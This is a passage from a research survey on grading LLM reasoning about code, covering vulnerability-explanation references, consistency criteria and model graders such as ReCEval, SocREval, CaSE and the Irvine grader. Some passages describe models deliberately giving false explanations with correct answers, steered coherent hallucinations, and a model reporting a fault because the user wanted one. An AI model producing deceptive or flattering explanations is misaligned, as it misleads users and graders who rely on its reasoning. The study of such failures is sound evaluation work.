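Yang and colleagues designed their grader, Opus 5.5, to make such distinctions. It first writes three to six conditions, such as what triggers the known flaw and which check is missing, that separate the flaw from similar ones. It then looks for a finding that meets them. Finally, it checks that the flaw is present in the code under review. Models often write almost the same report about a change and its repaired version, so a report on the repaired version could match the reference closely and still be false.

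Location is more useful as a filter. In *ABSENTIA* (2026), a study of access-control flaws in web applications, a program first discards findings that concern neither the right files nor the right web addresses. A model grader then judges the cause in those that remain. A security researcher who repeated the grader's task made the same decision as the grader in 81 of 85 cases.

### Real flaws that the reference leaves out

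A model may also find a real vulnerability that nobody has recorded. Suppose a function has both a documented buffer overflow and an undocumented way around its password check, and the model explains only the password flaw. Sun and Meng would count this reasoning as inaccurate because it doesn't match the CVE and the fix. That is reasonable for measuring how often a model finds a known flaw, but "lucky hit" is the wrong name for a correct verdict with a true explanation. Some hits in their table may be of this kind.

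Yang and colleagues don't treat unmatched findings as false, because their references don't cover every vulnerability in a change. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model grader sorts findings into matched and unmatched, and people then check a sample of the unmatched ones for plausibility. This is a practical compromise, since confirming every unmatched finding would take much more work and each may need its own investigation.

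The same difficulty affects patched functions. Datasets usually label them safe, but the label means only that the documented vulnerability is gone. If a model correctly describes a different flaw in the patched code, Sun and Meng count that as a false positive.

Pinzger and colleagues scored pairs under a strict rule and a lenient one. The strict rule counts any confirmed report on a patched function as an error, while the lenient rule counts it only if it describes the vulnerability that the patch fixed. Opus 5.5 was right for the right reason on 36.5% of pairs under the strict rule and 75.5% under the lenient one. The lenient rule also ignores line numbers, so the treatment of patched functions may explain only part of the difference. Neither figure shows how many of the reports of other vulnerabilities were true.

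Yang and colleagues included seven cases in which an attempted repair failed and an attacker could still reach the documented vulnerability. If a dataset labelled such code safe, a model that explained exactly why the repair had failed would be marked wrong and get no credit for its reasoning.

The model's own label can also be wrong. For example, the model might correctly explain how a patch works and then answer "vulnerable". Sun and Meng grade reasoning only when a model correctly reports a vulnerable function, so they would not grade this explanation.

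### Errors in the reference

Using the fix as a reference assumes that the changed lines reveal the cause. Pinzger and colleagues checked this by marking the statements that an attacker could exploit in 200 vulnerable functions. The patches changed only 37% of the 380 statements they marked. A typical fix adds a check before a dangerous copy operation and leaves the copy itself unchanged, so a grader that relied on changed lines could reject an explanation that pointed to the copy.

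They also had to replace four pairs because the vulnerable function contained no exploitable statement. Each of these functions lacked a statement it needed, and the effect appeared only in other functions. A model could explain such a flaw well without being able to name a dangerous line.

The label may also be wrong. *VulValidate* (2026), which audits vulnerability labels by attempting attacks on the code, compares two earlier audits by people and finds only moderate agreement (kappa 0.55). In ten cases where the tool confirmed a vulnerability, human auditors had decided that the supposed fix was unrelated to security. A reference explanation written for one of those functions might describe a vulnerability that doesn't exist.

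High agreement between model and human graders gives little protection against errors in the reference. GPT-4.1 agreed with two security researchers on 96% and 94% of the 50 explanations that Sun and Meng used to test it, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (92%). But the researchers worked from the same CVE description and fix as the model. If that reference identified the wrong line as the cause, all three would probably reject a correct explanation and accept one that repeated the mistake.

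### False steps before a correct cause

*From SFT to RL* (2026) accepts an analysis of vulnerable code only if both the verdict and the root cause are right. Even with a perfect reference, matching the root cause doesn't verify the steps leading to it.

A model might explain the program that expands ampersands this way: "The input can be any length. Each ampersand becomes five characters, but the buffer allows for only four, so the program is vulnerable." The cause is right and would match the reference, but the first sentence is false because the program accepts at most 31 characters. The mistake may not matter to a developer who only needs to enlarge the buffer, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether the model can follow a length check.

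Requiring the right exploitation mechanism, as Sun and Meng do, makes the test harder but doesn't close this gap. The model might add that an attacker could overflow the buffer with 20 ampersands. A grader might well accept this because the mechanism is correct, but 20 ampersands take up only 101 of the buffer's 129 characters, so they don't overflow it.

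## Consistency: whether the claims agree with one another

The rubric's fourth dimension, consistency, covers conflicts between claims in the same explanation, which a grader can find without a reference. Suppose an explanation of `last_index` contains both the claim that the loop stops at the first match and the claim that it continues to the end of the list. At least one claim is wrong, and a grader can tell this without knowing whether the function has a bug. This makes consistency especially useful for code that nobody has analysed yet.

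Following Johnson-Laird and colleagues, the rubric treats claims about code as consistent if a single program could make them all true. For the two running examples, this test gives the opposite result from the one a benchmark would give.

Explanation A claims that `last_index` is buggy because its loop skips the last element. A function with the loop `range(len(xs) - 1)` would fit that description and would be buggy, so Explanation A passes on consistency, even though it describes a different function from the one being analyzed. Explanation B fails because its verdict contradicts its own worked example. A grader could see this from the explanation and the function's stated purpose, without reading the code.

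### Consistent but false

Explanation A is invented, but CodeRQ-Bench contains a real chain with the same problem. DeepSeek-R1 had to write a Python function that resets a program's logging, the system that records messages while the program runs. Its ten-step plan included shutting down logging, removing the old settings and restoring the defaults. The steps fit together well, but Li and colleagues point out that, according to Python's documentation, `logging.shutdown()` should be called only when a program exits, and the program should not use logging after that. The annotators labelled the chain incorrect, but CaSE, an automatic grader that scores each step for relevance and coherence, gave it full marks.

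In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) produced chains like this on purpose. They altered the internal activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to push it towards or away from the right answer, and had it write its reasoning before answering. One task was to judge which of two words comes first alphabetically. When they pushed the model towards the wrong answer, sound reasoning mostly gave way to what they call coherent hallucinations, which argue logically from a false premise. For example, to defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house", the model wrote that "i" comes before "h".

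On factual questions, the same intervention also sometimes made the model state true facts and then give an answer that contradicted them. A consistency check would catch those replies but pass the coherent hallucinations. The experiment shows that a model can keep an argument consistent by changing the premises to suit the answer, but the intervention was artificial and the questions weren't about code, so it doesn't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

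### Four meanings of consistency

Researchers use the word "consistency" for several properties that can come apart. Each example in the table fails in a different way.

| Property | Failure in an explanation of `last_index` |
|---|---|
| The steps don't contradict each other | "The loop stops at the first match. After a match, it carries on to the end." |
| Each step follows from earlier steps or from the code | "The loop can reach every position in the list. It therefore returns the last match." |
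| The final answer follows from the reasoning | "It gives 0 for the value 3 in [3, 5, 3], but should give 2." Final answer: not buggy. |
| The reasoning holds across related inputs | The model says that the function returns the first match. After someone renames `xs` to `items`, it says that the function returns the last. |

The claim that the loop "therefore" returns the last match is easy to overlook because it doesn't contradict anything before it. A loop that can reach every position could return the last match if the function stored each match and returned only after the loop ended. This function doesn't do that, so the explanation lacks a reason for its conclusion.

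The example with the renamed variable is different because each explanation could be consistent by itself. A grader has to compare the two to see the problem.

### The published rules

Li and colleagues have three consistency rules for summaries and four for bug detection. Each applies to one explanation at a time, so none covers consistency across related inputs. The table leaves out one rule for bug detection, which is about evidence.

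| Property | Summaries | Bug detection |
|---|---|---|
| No contradictions | No self-contradictory statements about what the code does | No contradiction of earlier claims; no conflicting roles for the same code element; stable terminology and level of abstraction |
| Steps follow | Each step follows from the previous step or from the code | No separate rule |
| Answer follows | The reasoning steps must support the final summary | No separate rule |

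The rule missing from the table forbids conclusions "without sufficient grounding in the code". A grader can't apply it without checking the code, and an explanation can break it without contradicting itself, as Explanation A does. Explanation A therefore fails on consistency after all if the published rules are taken literally, but for the same reason it fails on comprehension. Moving this rule to another dimension would let the consistency score measure something separate.

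More surprisingly, no bug-detection rule requires the verdict to follow from the reasoning. In the reply quoted earlier, PaLM 2 concluded that an attacker could inject commands and then answered "safe". The rule against contradicting earlier claims applies here only if the grader treats the final answer as a claim. That seems the sensible reading, but it isn't stated in the guidelines.

The rule about stable terminology matters because a shift in a word's meaning can hide a contradiction. Suppose an explanation reads: "The loop stops at the last match it finds. The function therefore returns the last match." The two sentences seem to agree only because both use the word "last." In the first, it means the most recent match, which is also the only one the loop finds. In the second, it means the match nearest the end of the list.

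The requirement for a stable level of abstraction is harder to defend. A good explanation often states what a function does and then works through an example line by line, which changes the level of abstraction without introducing any error.

The rule about conflicting roles would catch an explanation that calls `i` a position in one sentence and an element of the list in another. Graders need to allow for code that changes a value's role. One correct chain in CodeRQ-Bench describes how to turn a version number such as "3.12" into a pair of integers: split the text at the dot, convert each part to an integer, and put the integers in a tuple, Python's fixed list. The data is a string, then a list, then a tuple, and these descriptions don't conflict because they apply at different times. ReCEval, which looks for contradictions using a model trained on ordinary prose, gave this chain only 0.21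 out of 1, partly because it treated successive instructions as possible contradictions.

Requiring each step to follow from "the previous step" is also too strict if taken literally, because a step may depend on something established much earlier. Lu and colleagues avoid this with a format in which each inference cites the numbers of the earlier steps it relies on. A grader can then check each inference against the steps it cites, and a program can flag any inference that cites none.

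### Whether the answer matches the reasoning

Graders of other kinds of problems often use a separate criterion to check whether the final answer agrees with the reasoning. *RuCL* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images, such as geometry diagrams and charts. Its criterion passes an answer that follows logically from the reasoning, even if the answer is wrong. It fails an answer that contradicts the reasoning, is picked at random after inconclusive reasoning, or is a lucky guess, which the paper defines as a correct answer reached through wrong reasoning.

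In their example of a lucky guess, the model had to find the length of side *BC* in a right-angled triangle, *ABC*. The correct answer is 20. The model confused two heights and got *BC* = 3*AC*/2, where *AC* was unknown. It then wrote that "given the ratio and the height", *BC* = 20. The grader failed the answer because nothing in the working produced that number.

The definition of a lucky guess is ambiguous in cases like Explanation A, where the reasoning is wrong but the correct verdict follows from it. If every correct answer with wrong reasoning counts as a lucky guess, Explanation A fails. It would be strange to score consistency this way, because an equally wrong explanation with a wrong verdict would pass as long as the two matched. Chen and colleagues include "non-sequitur" in their definition, which suggests that they mean only answers that don't follow from the reasoning. On that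 reading, Explanation A passes.

They tested the criterion on 2,000 problems with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, before training it further. Its answers passed 91.7% of the time, although only 47.9% of them were correct, so at least 43.8% of the answers were wrong but consistent with the reasoning. The model passed less often, 69.4% of the time, on a separate criterion for coherence between steps, which forbids unexplained jumps, circular arguments and self-contradiction.

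*AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler check, also on questions about images. (It is unrelated to the similarly named paper by Rao and Callison-Burch.) Without seeing the correct answer, a model grader decides only whether the reasoning and the final answer match. In one case, a model measured a line as "approximately 5 cm long" and then gave 4 as its final answer.

They combine this check with correctness to get a stricter accuracy score. If *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and *s* is 1 when the answer matches the reasoning and 0 otherwise, then

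strict accuracy = average of *c* × *s* over all questions.

The table gives averages over five benchmarks for five of the 11 models tested, all small open models. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Model | Correct | Correct and matching | Share of correct answers that don't match |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRubric | 55.3% | 53.2% | 4% |
| VL-Rethinker | 54.2% | 49.2% | 9% |
| Vision-G1 | 53.9% | 48.4% | 10% |
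| NoisyRollout | 52.4% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Perception-R1 | 51.2% | 50.1% | 2% |

VL-Rethinker ranks above NoisyRollout and Perception-R1 on correct answers alone, but below both when the answer must also match the reasoning. Human reviewers checked 100 of the grader's decisions and found that it had caught over 85% of the mismatches and that over 90% of those it reported were real. The sample is small, but errors of that size would not explain the gap between a model that loses 2% of its correct answers when consistency is required and one that loses 10%.

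Checking only that the reasoning and the final answer match does not catch false reasoning. Explanation A would count as both correct and matching. The triangle answer might too, because its working ends by stating that *BC* is 20, which is also the final answer. A grader also has to check whether the reasoning supports the answer.

Mismatches also occur in larger models. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), from a team at the research institute BAAI, compared models' answers with the conclusions of their reasoning. Depending on the model, the two differed in 0% to 8.0% of cases on college course questions and 0% to 14.9% on word puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate on the puzzles, but the team could see only a summary of its reasoning. In one case, the summary ended with a wrong solution, while the reply gave the right one, which did not appear in the summary. The hidden chain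 may have contained the missing step. Incomplete summaries can't explain every mismatch, though, since Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus had a rate of 11.8% and its full chain was available.

The team also looked for answers that were more or less certain than the reasoning behind them. This mismatch was much more common, affecting up to 52.5% of answers to course questions and 93.7% of answers to puzzles. It matters for code because the rubric requires conclusions to give a single, unambiguous verdict. A model that can't tell whether a function should handle repeated values can meet that requirement by answering "buggy" without qualification, but then its answer doesn't reflect the doubt in its reasoning. Asking for a verdict and a separate statement of confidence would avoid this conflict.

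None of these rates comes from explanations of code, and most of the models date from 2025 or earlier. A newer one, Gemini 3 Pro, had one mismatch in each of the two sets of questions when the FlagEval team asked it each question once. The rates are better evidence that the frequency of mismatches varies widely between models than of how common mismatches are now.

### Related versions of the same code

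An evaluator can test consistency by changing the code and asking the model about it again. The explanation of the root cause should stay the same if the change doesn't affect the program's behaviour, such as renaming a variable, but it should no longer report the fault if the change repairs it. Lu and colleagues found a large fall in scores after rewriting code, which shows that many models fail when the explanation should stay the same.

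One study pairs vulnerable code from real projects with its patched version to test how models reason about code after a repair. Even the strongest models, such as Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, reasoned correctly about both versions in fewer than 30% of pairs.

Lu and colleagues conclude from this that a model that correctly identifies a vulnerability fails to understand the patch more than 70% of the time. That doesn't follow, because the 30% is a share of all pairs, including those where the model never understood the vulnerability. Suppose a model correctly explains 40 of 100 vulnerable functions and the patched versions of 28 of those 40. It gets 28% of the pairs right, but it fails on the patch for only 12 of the 40 vulnerabilities it understood, or 30%.

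The figure also combines consistency with correctness. In the report described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 blamed a call to `sprintf` when the real fault was in a call to `strncpy`. If the patch changed only the `strncpy` call, a model that stuck to its explanation would call the patched version vulnerable too. It would be consistent, but its explanation would be wrong both times. If it called the patched version safe, both verdicts would be right, but the model would have contradicted itself, because the `sprintf` call it blamed would still be there.

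A grader could test for this directly by checking whether the patch removes the cause the model named. If it doesn't, the model should give the same verdict on both versions. This test needs only the two versions of the code and what the model wrote about the vulnerable one, without a reference explanation.

### Corrections and contradictions in long chains

A grader who applies the rule against contradicting earlier claims literally will fail any model that corrects itself. The coherence criterion in *RuCL* has the same problem, because it fails reasoning that "flips stance mid-way". Graders need a way to tell a correction from a contradiction.

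Two examples from Jia and colleagues show that announcing a correction isn't enough. In one, a model was asked how many rhombuses, each 0.4 units wide, make up a door 8 units wide. It correctly divided 8 by 0.4 to get 20, but halved this to 10 on the grounds that it had counted each rhombus twice, and added 1 to get 11. It then wrote that "upon revising the structure" the number should be 20. The answer is right, but the model never explained what was wrong with halving or adding 1.

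In the other example, a model solved 2*z* − 15 = 7 and correctly got 11. Because 11 was not among the answer choices, the model wrote that it would recheck and then gave *z* as 12, which would make the left side 9 instead of 7. The grader marked this as inconsistent, since the model had no mathematical reason to change its answer. A model reviewing code might similarly find no fault but report one anyway because the user had asked for one.

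A reasonable standard is that a reversal counts as a correction if the model gives a reason that bears on the earlier claim and then stops relying on that claim. The following explanation of `last_index` meets it:

> The loop seems to skip the last element. But `range(3)` gives 0, 1 and 2, so it covers all of [3, 5, 3]. The real problem is that the function returns at the first match, so the code is buggy.

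This one does not:

> The loop skips the last element. On reflection, the loop covers the whole list, but the function returns at the first match. The fix is to search from the back and make the range one longer. The code is buggy.

The model withdraws its first claim without giving a reason, then proposes a longer range, which makes sense only if that claim is true. A grader who looked only for phrases such as "on reflection" would accept the correction and miss that the proposal contradicts it.

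A grader can list the claims that the model still relies on at the end and check them against each other. This list excludes rejected suppositions, since a model that writes "suppose the loop skips the last element" and then rules it out never claimed that the loop does so. The list is harder to compile when a model silently abandons one line of thought and starts another, because the grader has to guess which earlier claims still stand. A summary of a hidden chain may also omit why the model revised a claim, which can make a proper correction look like a contradiction.

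A correction can also make the reasoning worse. A model might first say, correctly, that `last_index` returns at the first match, and then write, "But `return` takes effect only when the loop has finished, so the function gives the last match." The explanation should pass on consistency, because the model has withdrawn its earlier claim, given a reason and kept to its new position. But it should fail on comprehension, because the reason is false. `return` ends the function immediately.

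## Language models as graders of reasoning

Three experts can label a few hundred reasoning chains, but a benchmark that tests many models produces far more than people can read. Most researchers therefore use model graders. Lee and Hockenmaier describe three common ways to instruct a grader. It can judge the whole chain at once, look for the first wrong step, or judge a single step from the question and the steps before it. Both the instructions and the rule for combining the grader's judgments into one score affect which errors are missed.

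### Three graders built for other subjects

Li and colleagues tested the existing graders ReCEval, SocREval and CaSE on code. The first two date from 2023, so they are now mainly of historical interest, but their designs show problems that designers of newer graders still have to solve.

Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, treated a reasoning chain as an informal proof. Their program splits each step into claims, then treats one claim as the conclusion and the others as premises. In the step "the loop returns at the first match, so the function gives the first position", the conclusion is the part after "so". Small language models then score the step in three ways:

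- Correctness within the step is the probability that the premises entail the conclusion.
- Correctness between steps is 1 minus the highest probability that the conclusion contradicts the question or an earlier conclusion.
- Informativeness is how much the step helps to predict the final answer. If a step raises the probability of the answer from 0.25 to 0.5, the gain is log(0.5 / 0.25) ≈ 0.69.

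On each measure, the chain gets the score of its worst step. Informativeness depends on the model's own answer, so a step that leads to a wrong answer can still score well.

Prasad and colleagues measured success by the correlation between their scores and known errors, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation was 0.89 for invented facts they planted in correct chains. It was only 0.36 for human ratings of the overall quality of model-written chains on grade-school mathematics, and 0.22 for the same ratings on questions about a paragraph. The tasks differ, but the gap suggests that planted errors are much easier to detect than natural ones.

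*SocREval* (He, Zhang and Roth, 2023) used the large model GPT-4 instead. The prompt tells GPT-4 to answer the question itself, analyse the other model's response in light of its own, and then give a score from 1 to 5. Across four sets of reasoning chains, the scores had a correlation of 0.58 with human ratings, up from 0.40 when GPT-4 only gave a score. Writing an answer first gives the grader something to compare the response with when there is no reference. But if GPT-4 makes the same mistake as the model it is grading, the comparison will make the mistake look correct.

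*What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaSE, a method that shows the grader one step at a time, along with the question and the earlier steps. The grader decides whether the step is relevant to the question and whether it follows from the earlier steps. Hiding the later steps is meant to prevent hindsight bias, in which a convincing ending makes an early mistake look reasonable.

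Hiding the later steps of a solution helped weak graders most. Do and colleagues had mathematics teachers label the steps of 100 solutions to grade-school problems. When judging whether steps were correct, the small model Phi-3.5-mini was right 59% of the time if it saw the whole solution and 86% of the time if it saw only the earlier steps. GPT-4o improved only from 90% to 93%. On harder problems, hiding the later steps made no difference to GPT-4o's judgments of whether one step followed from another.

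The method is also awkward for explanations of code, which often give the verdict first. Explanation A begins "The function is buggy", and a grader that sees only those words can't judge whether a good reason will follow. A grader that judges each step without seeing later ones also can't give the model credit for correcting a mistake later.

### Combining the steps

A grader that judges steps separately needs a rule for scoring the whole chain. The strict rule, which Do and colleagues use for whole solutions, requires every step to pass. This makes sense in principle because one false step can ruin an argument, but it magnifies the grader's mistakes.

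Suppose a chain has ten sound steps, and the grader judges each correctly 95% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the probability that all ten steps pass is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

so the strict rule rejects 40% of sound chains. With 20 steps, it rejects 64%. To keep the rejection rate at 5% for ten steps, the grader would have to be right about 99.5% of the time on each one.

Averaging the step scores avoids this but creates the opposite problem. If nine of ten steps are sound and the tenth contains a fatal error, a perfect grader gives the chain 0.9. A completely sound chain also gets 0.9 if the grader wrongly fails one step, so the average can't distinguish this correct explanation from the useless one.

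Both problems come from treating all steps as equally important. A wrong remark about a variable name matters less than a wrong claim about when a loop ends, and a heading isn't a claim at all. Li and colleagues print a case in which this matters, the correct chain about the C++ program that finds the widest gap between points. CaSE passed 16 of its 18 steps on everything, but it failed two section headings, and the chain scored 1 out of 3. ReCEval gave it about 0.09 out of 1. (The paper is inconsistent about how CaSE combines steps. The main text describes an average, but an average would have given this chain a high score.)

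### How the early graders did on code

Li and colleagues treated a score as high if it was at or above the midpoint of the grader's scale. The score disagreed with the human label in 1,069 cases. In 709 of these, the grader missed an error, giving a high score to incorrect reasoning. The other 360 were false alarms, in which it gave a low score to correct reasoning.

These counts look worse relative to the size of the benchmark. CodeRQ-Bench has 356 correct chains and 376 incorrect ones, so three graders produce 1,068 scores for correct chains and 1,128 for incorrect ones.

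| | Scored high | Scored low | Share scored high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 708 | 360 | 66% |
| Incorrect reasoning | 709 | 419 | 63% |

Overall, the graders were almost as likely to give a high score to incorrect reasoning as to correct reasoning. The midpoint is a somewhat arbitrary threshold, and a better one might have helped. But on most of the datasets the graders ranked the chains badly, and a different threshold can't do much to fix that.

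Li and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 diagnose each of the 1,069 cases and sort the causes into five limitations. A case can involve several limitations. The researchers checked 65 of the diagnoses and accepted 61.

| Limitation | What goes wrong | Graders affected | Missed errors as a share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside evidence | The grader accepts a plausible claim without checking documentation or the rest of the project | All three, but ReCEval least | 85% |
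| Ambiguity ignored | The grader doesn't notice that the task is unclear and the model has guessed | All three | 77% |
| Poor combination of steps | One misjudged step sinks the chain, or good steps hide a fatal one | ReCEval and CaSE | 25% |
| Self-made reference | The grader compares the chain with its own answer, which has the same flaw | SocREval | 97% |
| Code misread as prose | The grader misinterprets statements about code | ReCEval | 9% |

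The first two limitations and the self-made reference mostly make a grader too lenient. The other two mostly make it too strict.

One example of missing evidence is the chain that misuses `logging.shutdown()` in a running program. CaSE gave it full marks, and SocREval gave it 4 out of 5. ReCEval scored it just under 0.5, which counts as a low score and therefore a correct judgment, but it did so because it wrongly found a contradiction between two steps that don't conflict.

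In another case, DeepSeek-R1 had to write a function that returns a list of "silenced" command-line arguments, a term the task description doesn't define. The model treated an argument as silenced if its value is `False`, although an argument can also be `False` by default or because the user left it out. SocREval gave the reasoning chain 5 out of 5 because GPT-4's own answer did the same.

Some of the 709 errors the grader missed may be unlucky guesses about unclear tasks rather than bad reasoning. A programmer with only that description would also have had to guess, and the label "incorrect" reflects tests the model couldn't see. GPT-5.2 had to explain why the grader's score was wrong in every case, so it could not question the label.

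### How the Irvine grader works

Li and colleagues built the Irvine grader in response to these limitations. It judges the chain as a whole, so it doesn't need to combine steps. Both of its stages use GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model from 2024.

In the first stage, the model reads the task, the reasoning chain and the output, searches the web if it wants to, and gives its mark *r* from 1 to 10. The prompt warns that most model-written reasoning contains errors and that most marks should fall between 3 and 7. The base score is

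*p* = (*r* − 1) / 9,

which turns a mark of 1 into 0 and a mark of 10 into 1. The chain with `logging.shutdown()` got a mark of 4, for a base score of 0.33, after a search found the documentation.

In the second stage, the model estimates two more numbers between 0 and 1. One is *a*, how ambiguous the task is, where 0 means that only one answer is acceptable and 1 means that any experienced developer would have to ask questions first. The other is *h*, how well the reasoning handles the ambiguity. A chain that names the ambiguity and explains its choice gets a high *h*, and one that silently picks an interpretation gets a low one. The grader then calculates a penalty:

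δ = *a* × min(2*h* − 1, 0) if *a* ≥ 0.4, and δ = 0 otherwise.

The final score is *p* + δ, or 0 if that is negative. Because of the minimum, an *h* of 0.5 or more gives no penalty, so handling ambiguity well can prevent one but cannot raise the score.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a function that has to add some settings to a program in the statistical language R. The description doesn't specify which settings. DeepSeek-R1 chose three, including turning off warnings, and didn't mention that it was guessing. The grader gave *r* = 6, *a* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.2, so

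*p* = (6 − 1) / 9 ≈ 0.556,

δ = 0.5 × (2 × 0.2 − 1) = 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.3,

and the final score should be 0.556 − 0.3 = 0.256. The paper instead prints 0.466, which implies a penalty of only 0.09. Both scores are below 0.5, so the verdict is the same, but the discrepancy leaves it unclear whether the published results come from the published formula. Anyone who reimplements the grader should check this first.

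The threshold of 0.4 also makes the penalty jump. With *h* = 0, a chain loses nothing on a task with an ambiguity of 0.39 but loses 0.4 on one with an ambiguity of 0.40. Li and colleagues chose 0.4 because it gave the best average results on the four datasets they then used for testing, which makes those results slightly optimistic.

Like the human labels, the final score is a single judgment and isn't broken down into the rubric's four dimensions.

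### What the results mean

The main measure of success is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct chain scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives an expected AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

For example, suppose two correct chains score 0.8 and 0.6, and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The correct chain scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect chain, so the AUROC is 0.75.

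Li and colleagues also report Somers' D, the correlation that Prasad and colleagues used. With only two labels, it is the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly, which in this example is 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5. This always equals twice the AUROC minus one. On CoderEval-RE, for instance, the Irvine grader's AUROC is 0.6905 and its Somers' D is 0.3811. The two columns in the results therefore contain the same information and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

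The table gives the AUROC of the Irvine grader, of the best of six other graders on each dataset, and of a plain model grader that also used GPT-4o-mini. The last two columns show the Irvine grader with one part removed.

| Dataset | Irvine grader | Best of six others | Plain grader | No web search | No ambiguity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoderEval-RE (writing functions) | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
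| SWEbench-RE (changing large projects) | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| ClassEval-RE (summaries) | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| DebugBench-RE (bug detection) | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The Irvine grader did best on every dataset, leading its best competitor by 0.04 to 0.12. The improvement of "up to 0.26" in the paper's abstract is over the worst competitor. An AUROC of about 0.7 means that the grader ranks an incorrect chain above a correct one in roughly three of every ten pairs, which is too unreliable for deciding whether to trust a particular explanation.

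The result for large projects is especially uncertain because SWEbench-RE has only 21 correct chains. The margin of error is about ±0.14 by a standard approximation, so the true value could be close to 0.5.

Removing web search hurt the grader most, particularly on large projects, where it did no better than guessing. This fits the idea that graders need evidence. But many of these tasks come from public projects and exercise websites, so a search for a technical claim could also turn up the accepted fix or a model solution. Comparing results with and without search doesn't show whether the grader checked a claim or looked up the answer. A fairer test would restrict the search to official documentation.

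Even without search, the Irvine grader did much better on three of the four datasets than the plain grader, which used the same model. Much of that gap probably comes from the Irvine grader's more detailed instructions, since the ambiguity penalty had little effect outside code generation.

### Whether the grader is scoring the answer

A grader of reasoning is useful only if its score provides information that the answer doesn't. The Irvine grader is given the output as well as the reasoning chain, and part of its task is to judge whether the reasoning leads to an output that solves the problem. A model could follow those instructions by checking the code and scoring the chain to match.

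CoderEval-RE can't show whether this happens, because its reasoning labels match the test outcomes. Li and colleagues report identical results on it whether they use the reasoning labels or the test outcomes, so the AUROC of 0.69 may reflect only skill at predicting whether a program works.

The early graders had similar problems. SocREval prompts GPT-4 to consider both the explanation and the answer, so the answer can affect the score for the reasoning. CaSE does better because it gives the grader one step at a time, so an answer at the end can't affect the scores for earlier steps.

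One test of a grader is whether it can tell good reasoning from bad when all the answers are correct. *Solver to System* (2026) uses this test for code that simulates physical systems. A model grader read 488 explanations from cases where a model had correctly called the code invalid, and judged whether the stated reason was right. Most of the explanations mentioned the verdict, so the researchers couldn't hide it and instead told the grader to ignore it. A human expert independently judged 20 of the explanations and agreed with the grader at least 90% of the time on the type of fault and on whether the explanation made false claims about the code. With only 20 cases, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 70%.

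*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), however, cites research by Mohammadi in which model graders found only 45% of the defects in an AI agent's work when its final answer was correct. Researchers can also test a grader by planting a fault that leaves the final reply unchanged, as in *trajectory-judge* (2026). They then know exactly what the grader should find, although the results for ReCEval suggest that planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

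Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether models recognise right answers with wrong reasons in their own writing. They told ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to answer a question correctly but give a false explanation, without admitting that it was false. Each model then judged whether its own text contained a correct answer with incorrect or misleading reasoning, without being told where the text came from. Another version used explanations that left out a necessary step.

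The scores are corrected for chance, so 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect agreement. The average was 0.58 for wrong reasons and −0.08 for incomplete ones. Since guessing is right half the time, these scores correspond to about 79% and 46% agreement. Models did no better than chance at recognising the incomplete explanations they had just written. In code analysis, this would make it hard for them to apply the rule that an explanation must acknowledge every bug, because a grader has to notice what is missing.

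However, the test is an imperfect measure of a grader's skill. A model's attempt at a false explanation may accidentally be true, in which case "no" is the right reply. More importantly, the test always counts "yes" as agreement, so a model that says yes to everything gets a perfect score. GPT-4o scored 1.00 on wrong reasons and the newer GPT-5 scored −0.05, but these scores don't show that GPT-4o is the better grader. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate agreement from a tendency to say yes.

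### Whether separate scores are really separate

*Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model grader's scores on four dimensions provide four distinct pieces of information, as such a rubric is meant to. GPT-4o-mini graded reasoning chains from nine small open models, giving each chain separate scores from 1 to 5 for internal consistency, logical flow, usefulness of the steps, and factual grounding in the question.

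The four scores measured roughly two distinct things. Consistency, flow and usefulness were nearly interchangeable, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 would mean that they ranked everything in the same order. Factual grounding was more independent, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.61 with the other three.

There are at least two possible explanations. One is that a model that understands a problem tends to write steps that are both useful and consistent. Another is the halo effect, which is a serious possibility here because the grader also received the correct answer, and knowing that a chain of reasoning led to a wrong answer could lower all its marks.

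Human graders provided some support for the scores. On 500 samples, the model's marks were within one point of the human marks 78% of the time. That is a lenient standard on a five-point scale, since two sets of random marks would meet it 52% of the time. The correlation of 0.73 between human and model scores is better evidence of the scores' quality, but it doesn't show whether the dimensions are distinct.

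None of the chains were explanations of code, so the figures may not carry over to the four-part rubric, but the same risk applies. Comprehension resembles factual grounding, so a grader might well score it separately while giving analysis, conclusion and consistency much the same mark. A direct test would be to damage a good explanation in one respect only. If inserting a contradiction about `last_index` lowers the comprehension score as much as the consistency score, the grader isn't measuring the two separately.

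### Stronger graders

Newer models are better at finding errors than GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested several of these newer models on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to competition mathematics problems in which people have labelled every step. About 42% of the steps are wrong.

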